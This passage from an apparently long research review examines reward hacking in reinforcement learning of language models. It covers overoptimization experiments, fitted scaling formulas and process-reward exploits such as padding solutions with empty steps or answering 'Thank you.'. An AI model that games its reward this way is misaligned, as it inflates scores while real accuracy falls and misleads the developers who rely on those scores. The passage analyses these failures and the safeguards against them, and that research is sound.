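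*R-Align* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that accuracy on such tests is enough. It trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each of two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, under the same conditions. The judges' scores on three standard benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but with RRM-32B as judge, the policy's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

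This experiment is better evidence than DeepSeek's plot because the proxy reward rises and the run with the other judge serves as a control. The independent measure is a mix of tests, and some of them are closer to what a judge of general quality should reward than Codeforces is to helpfulness. But we can't tell from the scores alone how the policy exploited the judge, and the experiment doesn't compare generative judges with scalar ones. It does show that a judge can be hacked even if it writes out its assessment, and that a developer who chooses between two judges by their benchmark scores could pick the one that ruins the policy.

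NVIDIA reports that responses grew rapidly longer when the policy trained on the judge's scores alone. NVIDIA argues that this was not reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the chain of thought and the judge received only the final answer. That rules out the most obvious exploit, a judge that gives longer text higher scores, as the cause of most of the growth.

For V4, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models altogether. The policy itself judges responses against written rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek says this needs few human annotations and results in "highly robust scoring", but gives no measurement to support the second claim.

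A frozen reward model can become less accurate as the policy's answers change. A judge that shares the policy's weights changes along with it, so it may score the latest answers more accurately. But an update that makes the policy write in a certain style could also make the judge rate that style more highly, and scores would then rise without the answers improving.

### Scores can fall without a learned reward

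One observation in the reports bears directly on DeepSeek's reward-hacking plot, in which a coding score fell while a helpfulness reward rose. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA says that training on a single kind of task often irreversibly damaged performance on other benchmarks. That training used verifiable rewards, so a preference model can't have caused the damage.

Zhipu AI likewise warns that training on one objective after another can erode skills the model already had. To recover those skills, it added a final stage in which GLM-5 learns from its own earlier checkpoints. DeepSeek says it merged V3.2's tasks into one stage to avoid the same problem. None of the three developers gives figures for the loss, but all treat it as a normal effect of training in stages. This makes it more likely that the Codeforces curve fell as a side effect of training on something else.

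NVIDIA adds, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, that training on all tasks at once is "less prone to reward hacking" than its earlier staged approach. If so, how easily a reward model gets hacked depends partly on what else the policy is learning, and results from a run on helpfulness alone would overstate the risk. But NVIDIA gives no figures for this claim either, and a developer who counted every lost capability as hacking could reach the same conclusion even if the policy never exploited the reward model.

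### Why silence proves little

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the field's published record as "by construction, the small fraction of runs that worked", so the missing data does not show that hacking is rare. A technical report accompanies a finished model, and developers have little reason to describe a run they abandoned.

A lack of published failures would be weak evidence that learned rewards don't get hacked in long runs. Suppose, hypothetically, that eight teams each tried a learned reward in a long run, the policy hacked it every time, and each team had a one-in-ten chance of publishing the failure. There would still be about a 43% chance that none of them published. The real reports are also less independent than this example assumes, since six of the eight come from two companies, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reuses the judging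 recipe from Nemotron 3 Nano.

Teams that avoid learned rewards have no data of their own to publish on whether those rewards get hacked. Alibaba's reasoning run for its largest Qwen3 model used 3,995 questions with verifiers, and in 170 steps it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1. That is a good result for verifiers, but it can't show how a scalar reward model would have done with the same questions, and it gave Alibaba little reason to test one.

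Companies also gain from describing their current judges as robust, so these claims deserve less credit than DeepSeek's single plot. Verma, who worked with one or a few GPUs and organised a book around failed runs, had an incentive to report failures. In one of those runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, but the book is about rewards computed by a program rather than a learned model.

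## What did the earlier overoptimization experiments establish?

DeepSeek cited a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues when it wrote that process reward models inevitably lead to reward hacking. That paper is part of a group of experiments that OpenAI and Anthropic ran between 2020 and 2022. Unlike most developers of reasoning models, these researchers published runs in which a policy got worse by an independent measure as it trained against a learned reward. But they were training models to write summaries and short chat replies, so it's unclear how far their results apply to long reasoning runs.

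### People as the independent measure

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They paid people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the choices, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the summaries, while penalizing KL distance from the starting model.

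Moderate optimization against the reward model worked well. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries.

To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of theirs. They varied the weight of the KL penalty, so some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. People then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Quality rose under light optimization and then fell, even though the reward model predicted further gains. With enough optimization, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

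This is much better evidence than DeepSeek's plot, because people judged the same quality that the reward model had learned to predict. The judges were also fairly reliable, agreeing with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). However, the results compare separate policies that ended at different distances, rather than following a single long run into its decline.

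In the same paper, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling to test ROUGE, a rule-based score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Selecting for ROUGE stopped improving summaries sooner than selecting for the learned rewards did, and at a substantially lower quality. So on this task the fixed program was easier to overoptimize than the learned rewards. This suggests that how well a score tracks the goal can matter more than whether a neural network computes it. The result doesn't count against answer checkers in mathematics, because matching the right number is a far better sign of a correct answer than shared words are of a good summary.

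Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic devised a cheaper test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score its answers. The two models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

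The test exposes only mistakes that the two reward models don't share. If the people who labelled the data liked confident answers, for instance, both models would learn that preference from their halves. Bai and colleagues say the test is inconclusive for this reason. A growing gap also doesn't by itself amount to overoptimization. Crowdworkers who compared checkpoints from a later run found that the answers had improved significantly, though not in line with the reward model's predictions.

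Bai and colleagues also describe an exploit visible in the outputs. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The cause was probably the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply looks like, and a stock reply could score very well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. This fits NVIDIA's later claim that the mix of tasks affects how easily a policy hacks its reward.

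### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues wanted to fit curves to overoptimization, which takes far more human judgments than they could afford. They therefore replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. This "gold" model scored pairs of answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

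A policy with 1.2 billion parameters was then trained against each proxy using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. All but one set of experiments used no KL penalty. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues also print some answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked them by best-of-$n$ sampling.

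| Samples drawn | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado is a small example of overoptimization. The pothole shows a weakness in the method, because the gold model scored it above the correct answer, the sponge. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it can't capture such differences between the gold labels and what people want.

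The three studies compare as follows on the four checks.

| Check | Stiennon and colleagues | Bai and colleagues, split data | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy reward rises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An independent measure of the same goal falls | Yes, human preference | A gap opens; with small reward models, performance ends up poor | Yes, the gold model's score |
| A control run with another reward does not fall | No such run | Partly: larger reward models held up better | Partly: larger reward models held up better |
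| The outputs show the exploit | Samples from one heavily optimized policy | No samples from this test | Samples for one riddle, with no common exploit |

### Where the peak falls

Gao and colleagues summarize their reinforcement learning runs in one formula. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. The gold reward, relative to its starting value, is then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

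The square root makes the curve simpler because, as Bai and colleagues had noticed, reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$ for much of training. Their proposed explanation is that a small change to the policy raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but raises the KL distance in proportion to the square of that size.

In the formula, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. The peak comes where the slope is zero:

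$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The slope keeps falling as $d$ grows, so this is a maximum. The gold reward returns to its starting value when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. At that point, $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, and the KL distance is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

The values below are made up, with $\alpha = 1$ throughout. Rewards are in standard deviations of the gold score, the unit that Gao and colleagues use.

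| $\beta$ | KL distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL distance where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 13 | 1.6 | 94 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.36 | 35 | 2.1 | 259 |
| 0.20 | 2,981 | 10.9 | 22,026 |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.2 moves the peak from a KL distance of 20 to almost 3,000. Even a 10% error in a $\beta$ of 0.4 moves it to 13 or 35. To know when to stop, a developer would have to measure $\beta$ very accurately for its own reward model, and couldn't use a value from a different experiment. The average gain of 11 standard deviations in the last row is hard to believe, which is another reason to be careful about extrapolating.

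The reinforcement learning formula passed an easier test than the similar one Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$ sampling, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per question, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula could predict the later part of the runs when fitted to the early part, but the researchers had already seen the later part when they chose the formula. They also note that it probably fails near the start of training, where it gives an infinite slope.

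Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the formula on training methods that use no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a fixed set of preference pairs to raise the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

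Quality again rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL distance, fitted about as well as the formula, and the two curves predict different declines. If both peak at a KL distance of 20, the quadratic in $d$ predicts that the whole gain will be gone at 80, and the formula predicts that this will happen at 148.

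These results also make a fall in quality harder to interpret. DPO never scores new answers with a reward model, but some of these runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. A correction for length did not prevent this. A rise and fall in quality can therefore come from fitting preference data too hard, even without a separate reward model to exploit. A developer would need a control run or a visible exploit to attribute a fall to the reward model.

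### What makes hacking more or less severe

Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed, so larger proxies had later and higher peaks. Bai and colleagues compared seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and also found the larger ones more robust. When they trained policies against small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter model eventually gave the results low scores. Some of these runs became unstable, though, so exploits may not explain all of the decline.

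More preference data also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, once Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. The researchers found no clean rule for how much the extra data helped.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a rule in September 2026. They study a simplified model in which rewards follow a normal distribution. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move a KL distance of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain in gold reward is at most

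$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the gold rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, moving further can bring more improvement. Once the logarithm is smaller, the data are the limit, and moving further can't raise the maximum gain.

With DeepSeek's 66,000 preference pairs, the limit would be a KL distance of about 11.8 if $p$ were 1, its highest possible value. Doubling the number of pairs would raise the limit by only 0.7. Nobody has measured $p$ for DeepSeek's data, and a smaller $p$ would lower the limit.

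Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward each proxy could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which fitted much better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted equally well. Either way, extra data improve the result only modestly. Over the tested range, $M$ grows five-hundredfold while $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.5 to 3.6.

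The newest of these studies, however, selected or reweighted up to 8,192 answers from an unchanged model instead of training a policy. For best-of-$n$, that many answers corresponds to a KL distance of about 8. The study leaves policy training and human preferences to future work, so it provides no evidence on long reinforcement learning runs.

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger policy finds a reward model's flaws faster. They compared their usual policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

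Rafailov and colleagues found that model size did matter in their setting. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The two findings are compatible because in DPO and related methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy may capture the preferences more accurately.

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent hacking. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping. At a given KL distance from the starting policy, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but the same gold reward. It also stopped moving away from the starting policy sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can stop a run before its gold reward starts to fall,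 but can't increase the maximum gold reward the run could reach.

### From short answers to long reasoning

None of these experiments trained a model to reason at length. The summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study had fewer than 48 tokens, and Bai and colleagues capped answers at 32 tokens in their split-data test. Even Aouad and colleagues allowed only 1,024 tokens, whereas R1 uses 18,000 or more on the hardest competition problems.

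Longer outputs could make hacking worse, because a long text can differ from the reward model's training data in more ways. But DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final summary, which is much shorter. We can't tell from the early experiments which effect is larger.

The learned rewards differ as well: these researchers tested preference reward models, not outcome or process reward models.

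DeepSeek's helpfulness model was also much larger than any proxy Gao and colleagues tested. It had the same architecture as R1, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, while their largest proxy had 3 billion. They found that $\beta$ fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's size. If that trend continued, DeepSeek's reward model would be much harder to hack than any that OpenAI tested, and $\beta$ would eventually reach zero, where the formula predicts no decline at all. But it would be a mistake to trust the trend that far. Gao and colleagues advise caution because their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and a more capable policy might break the pattern.

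Bai and colleagues also tested whether training on a chat reward damages coding, as it may have done in DeepSeek's run. They took models they had fine-tuned on Python code and trained them for helpfulness and harmlessness, with preference data that contained almost no code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the small models generally got worse but the larger ones improved slightly, so training on a chat reward doesn't always damage coding. The small models also got worse on other language tests, which suggests that limited capacity was at least part of the problem. HumanEval is much easier than competitive programming, so these results don't rule out the loss that DeepSeek reported.

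### Why "inevitably" does not follow

For any positive $\beta$, the formula implies that the gold reward will eventually peak, return to its starting value and then fall without limit. This follows from the curve that Gao and colleagues chose, and their runs covered only a limited range of distances, so the formula doesn't establish DeepSeek's claim that hacking is inevitable.

A learned reward doesn't have to cause a decline. In the simplified model of Aouad and colleagues, if the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparison data, the average proxy reward equals the average gold reward for any policy that chooses its answers using those data. Training on such a proxy may stop helping, but it can't raise one average while lowering the other. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, sometimes badly, as the summaries from 2020 showed. But a developer can measure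 how accurate a reward model is on the policy's new answers, and improve it.

Even with a flawed reward model, the gold reward doesn't fall until the policy moves past the peak. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, optimizing the learned reward raises the gold reward throughout a run that ends at a KL distance of 15. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the same is true of a run that ends at 2,000. DeepSeek didn't publish the KL distance of its run or values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so we can't say where the peak should have been.

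The early experiments do support DeepSeek's milder statement, that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking".

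## Do learned rewards get hacked when models are trained on mathematics?

Mathematics is a cleaner test than summaries or chat because researchers can check a policy's answers against known ones. Accuracy then serves as the gold reward, in place of a second reward model or a panel of readers. Several groups have run this test since 2024, mostly with process reward models, which DeepSeek said "inevitably" lead to hacking. In some of these runs, accuracy collapsed while the learned reward kept rising, and the collapse did not take thousands of steps.

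### A policy that learned to write empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. (Jiaxuan Gao, the first author, is not the Gao who wrote the 2022 overoptimization study.) In the control run, the model earned reward only for correct answers. Other runs kept this reward and added a score from either an outcome reward model or a process reward model.

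To label steps for the process reward model, the researchers had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times. If any continuation reached the right answer, they labelled the latest step correct. This standard is generous, because a step that adds nothing barely changes the solution's chance of success and so can still be labelled correct.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
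| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers plus outcome score | 30.6% |
| Right answers plus summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |

The outcome score made no difference, probably because it estimates something the answer check already measures. With the step scores, the policy lost more than half of its original accuracy in one epoch (one pass through the training questions), and it did even worse in later epochs. The other trained policies had five epochs of training.

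The policy had learned to fill its solutions with short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, which asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which contained no mathematics but scored above 0.9. It then wrote "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The whole solution earned 146 points, while a correct answer was worth 5.

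Gao, Xu and colleagues then took a correct solution, added nonsense steps or repeated a step from the middle, and found that its total reward went up. Only the padding had changed, so this is the strong form of the fourth check. The experiment also passes the other three checks, because the policy collected very high learned rewards, its accuracy fell, and the control run improved.

### Why a sum pays for padding

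Suppose a policy can submit any of three made-up solutions to a problem. The honest one has a right answer and four steps that score 0.9 each. The padded one has a wrong answer, with three steps at 0.9, a mistaken step at 0.3 and then 60 empty steps at 0.12. The third is just the words "Thank you.", which the reward model scores 0.95. The table gives the reward from the step scores alone.

| Rule for combining step scores | Honest | Padded | "Thank you." |
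|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 10.2 | 0.95 |
| Clip at 0.8, then sum | 0 | −41.3 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

When the rewards are summed, the padded solution scores much higher. Five extra points for the right answer would raise the honest solution only to 8.6, and the policy could always add more empty steps. An answer check therefore doesn't prevent this exploit if the learned reward has no upper limit.

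Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two fixes, Clip and Delta. Clip replaces a step's score $r$ with $\min(r - \eta,\ 0)$, where the threshold $\eta$ is 0.8 here. Good steps then score 0 and each empty step scores −0.68, so the policy can't gain by adding steps.

Delta pays each step its own score minus the score of the next one. The last of the $K$ steps earns nothing, so that the answer check alone decides its reward, and the other terms cancel:

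$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

However many steps follow, the total is the score of the first one.

With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the answer check alone. MATH has 5,000 test problems, which gives each of these figures a standard error of about 0.65 points, so the difference could be due to chance. On five other models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the effect of the same change on accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 points. The repaired reward no longer did damage, but its benefit hardly justified running a second network.

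When the researchers tried a less drastic repair, normalising the step scores, accuracy fell from 29.7% after two epochs to 12.4% after five. A developer who stopped after the second epoch would have wrongly thought the reward was safe.

### Taking the minimum delays the failure

In a harder test, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained some of its policies without any answer check. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had labelled each step. On a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution, it beat the best score the benchmark's creators had reported, so an unusually poor reward model does not explain what followed.

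They used it to train three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems, for 500 or 1,000 training steps of 512 answers each. When they summed the scores for the steps in each answer, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. The reward model scored planning steps higher than attempts to solve the problem, so the policy learned to plan without solving. In one trigonometry problem, the policy described seven steps, including which identities to apply, but never put in a number.

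Their remedy is to reward a solution for its worst step. They multiply each step's score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With $T = 0.1$, the value they used, and steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the second step gets 99.7% of the weight. The three weighted rewards add up to 0.202, close to the minimum score of 0.2. Steps up to and including the worst one share the credit or blame for it, and later steps get almost none.

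This worked well for more than 200 steps. At step 270, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy on the training problems, which the researchers recorded but didn't use as a reward, fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave high scores to these harmless openings even though no solution followed.

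The control run, whose only reward was an answer check, remained stable. It used twice the learning rate of the run that failed, so overly large updates can't explain that failure. The exploit is also visible in the outputs, so this experiment passes all four checks.

Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in every run that relied on the reward model alone, and they call it inevitable. They support that claim much better than DeepSeek did, but their explanation covers only one fault in one type of reward model. A rule that gave zero to any response without a final answer would remove the reward for "Thank you.", and applying it wouldn't require the correct answer. The policy might then find something else to exploit, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

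The researchers also tried adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems. This kept training stable with the minimum, but training with the sum still collapsed at step 25. Their best model used both step scores and answer checks, and averaged 53.3 on the five benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for step scores alone and 48.3 for answer checks alone. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so the one for step scores does not reflect the collapse. Almost all of the advantage comes from one benchmark with 40 problems, where the combined model solved 33 and each of the others solved 24. On the other four, the three models' averages are within a point of each other. The gain in accuracy is therefore doubtful, and the stronger reason to include some answer checks is that they prevented the collapse with the minimum.

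Another failure in the same paper looks similar but has a different cause. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive solutions had started to pass the answer check, and within five updates the policy was repeating itself everywhere. Reward and accuracy fell together, so the run does not meet the first criterion for hacking.

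### Other reward models and a judge

In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward rose sharply under two process reward models, which score steps, while accuracy declined and the outputs became repetitive. A third, which ties its step scores more closely to the final outcome, held up. All three were neural networks, so that can't be why the first two failed. The third model's result suggests that process reward models don't always fail when a policy trains on them for long enough, although *Stop Summation* could leave that impression.

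*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the run that comes closest to developers' warnings about extended training. The reward came from a language model that answered questions about each solution, such as whether it was correct, without seeing the right answer. Accuracy improved strongly at first and then levelled off. When the researchers deliberately kept training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge answered "Yes" to. The policy's reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem.

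Putting the right answer in the judge's prompt for 1% of the problems was enough to prevent the collapse. This is an excellent control because so little else changed. The run also shows why a developer can't assume a learned reward is safe just because it works until accuracy levels off.

*Reward Under Attack*, by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), provides weaker evidence of harm. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on step scores alone, using problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A model this small can solve almost none of these problems, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and the result doesn't meet the second check.

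Their experiments do reveal a weakness in taking the minimum, which removes the incentive to pad a solution but can create an incentive to write almost nothing. They searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Against one small reward model that scored a solution by its last step, they raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. Against an Alibaba reward model that took the minimum, the best string they could find lowered the average from 0.66 to 0.44, because a string that helped one step hurt another. Yet the policy trained on the Alibaba model still exploited it by writing very little, which left few mistakes for the reward model to find. The policy that answered "Thank you." did much the same.

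### Does the Tülu 3 comparison show hacking?

The Allen Institute for AI compared rewards with and without a learned score while developing Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models. It took a model it had already tuned on preferences and trained it with PPO on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems. In one group of runs, the only reward was 10 points for a right answer. The other group added the score of a preference reward model trained on general chat data. Both groups were run at six strengths of KL penalty.

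The runs that used only the answer check did better on GSM8K. Adding the learned score made the results noisier, especially the average over a wider set of benchmarks. The developers concluded that it was better to leave the score out.

That is a sensible choice, but the comparison offers little evidence of hacking. It has a good control but passes none of the other three checks. The developers did not show the preference score rising while accuracy fell, or any outputs with an exploit. They did find that average scores usually fell as policies moved further from the starting model, which they call overoptimization. In this comparison, however, the policy furthest from the starting model by KL distance had the highest average.

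Noise from the preference score is enough to explain the result. Suppose all the sampled answers to an easy problem are right. The answer check gives them the same reward, so only the preference score separates them. The update then favours answers that read more like good chat replies, which may have nothing to do with mathematics. After many such updates, a policy could learn arithmetic more slowly without exploiting any flaw in the reward model.

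The table applies the four checks to this comparison and to the runs that make the best case for hacking.

| Learned reward | Proxy reward rises | Accuracy falls | Control holds up | Outputs show the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed step scores, Gao, Xu and colleagues | Yes, judging by sample solutions | Yes, from 24.9% to 11.2% | Yes, with answer checks | Empty steps |
| Minimum step score, Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from step 270 | Yes, with answer checks | "Thank you." |
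| Two step-scoring models, *Linking Process to Outcome* | Yes | Yes | Yes, with another learned reward | Repetition |
| Judge without answers, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | Yes | Yes, late in training | Yes, with 1% of answers | Formulaic reasoning |
| General preference score, Tülu 3 | Not shown | Lower than the control, but no decline shown | Yes, with answer checks | None shown |

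The list doesn't include outcome reward models. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested one only in combination with an answer check, and it did no harm. They cite an earlier study by Havrilla and colleagues (2024), in which PPO with only a reward model made performance worse. But noise could also cause such a drop, so the drop alone doesn't establish hacking.

### When a right answer always outranks a wrong one

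Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-Math models partly on a learned score, and released them with strong results. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), its reward model learned from about 618,000 problems with six solutions each. The labels recorded whether the final answer was right, so this was an outcome reward model, although Alibaba trained it by comparing right solutions with wrong ones, as in a preference model. The policy's reward was

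$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

where $r_m$ is the learned score and $r_v$ is 1 if a program finds the answer right and 0 otherwise. The first term always lies between 0 and 1. A right answer therefore earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. If a clumsy but correct solution has a learned score of −4, it earns 0.12. A persuasive wrong one with a score of 4 earns −0.12. No amount of padding can put a wrong answer ahead.

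The learned score still affects training because it ranks right answers against each other and wrong answers against each other. In a group where every answer is wrong, GRPO would push the policy towards the answers with the highest learned scores. Alibaba made such groups unlikely by keeping only questions that earlier models had answered correctly in two to five of eight attempts, and by sampling 32 answers to each. If each answer has a one-in-four chance of being right, the chance that all 32 are wrong is about 1 in 10,000.

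Alibaba reports no run with the answer check alone, so we can't tell whether the learned score helped. But there is some indirect evidence that the finished models hadn't hacked it. Alibaba drew eight answers per MATH problem from the 7-billion-parameter model. Picking the answer that the reward model scored highest gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the most common answer and 83.6% for a single answer. If the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly, picking by score should have been less accurate than taking the most common answer.

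*H²R* (2026) directly tests a similar safeguard, a reward that gives credit for good reasoning only if the final answer is right. Accuracy was 45.65% with this rule, 41.30% when wrong answers could earn some credit, and 39.13% when the reward just added the reasoning and answer scores. Without the rule, 34.2% of wrong answers received a high score for their reasoning, which gives the policy many opportunities to exploit the reward.

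The direction of the result makes sense, but the size of the effect is uncertain. All three percentages are consistent with a test of 46 problems, with 21, 19 and 18 solved. If the test was that small, the safeguard led to two or three more correct answers. The comparison also shows only that final accuracy was lower without the safeguard, not that the policy got worse as its reward rose.

Liu and colleagues list a method for code that works the same way, rewarding the reasoning only if the program runs correctly. This suggests that developers would do better to ask whether the learned score can ever outweigh a wrong answer than whether to use a neural network as a scorer. The learned score could outweigh a wrong answer in the run that filled up with empty steps, but not in Alibaba's.

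For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI trained a mathematics reward model that reasons before it gives a verdict. The model compares the solution with a reference answer, which makes it a model-based verifier. Kimi k1.5 is therefore not another counterexample, because its record doesn't show how a scorer would do without a reference answer.

### How long were these runs?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 10,000 steps. Cheng and colleagues' longest runs were set to run for up to 1,000 steps. The Tülu 3 comparison used about 100,000 answers in batches of 224, or roughly 450 batches. Gao, Xu and colleagues report training length in epochs, which can't be converted to steps without knowing the number of questions.

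Qwen2.5-Math may have come closer. With 66,000 questions, 32 answers to each and batches of 512, a single pass would take about 4,100 updates. But Alibaba doesn't say how many passes it completed, and it published no curves showing whether accuracy declined during training.

Short runs are enough to show that a reward can fail. A policy that answers "Thank you." after 270 steps has hacked its reward, and a developer planning 10,000 steps has more reason to worry than one planning a short run. However, the policies were small, with at most 7 billion parameters where the size is known, and a larger reward model might have taken longer to hack.

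Training stayed stable for 500 steps on the mathematics models with the combination of minimum step scores and a few answer checks, and for five epochs with the clipped rewards. Neither result rules out a later failure, because Verma's run with a programmed reward collapsed only at a point in training that most of the runs here didn't reach.

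## Does giving the judge a reference answer prevent hacking?

DeepSeek distrusts neural scorers, with one exception: a language model that checks the policy's answer against a known one. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes such a judge as "robust" against reward hacking, as a rule-based reward is. DeepSeek recommends these judges for questions with short answers, such as a phrase or a single sentence, but not for long-form writing.

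DeepSeek bases this on its investigations so far and gives no measurements. It describes only one use of such a judge in detail, and that was outside reinforcement learning. To select some of the 600,000 reasoning examples used to fine-tune R1, DeepSeek gave its V3 model a question, the reference answer and a candidate solution. V3 wrote an analysis and a verdict, and DeepSeek kept only the solutions that V3 judged correct. During reinforcement learning, programs scored the answers to reasoning questions.

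### Why developers want a model to check answers

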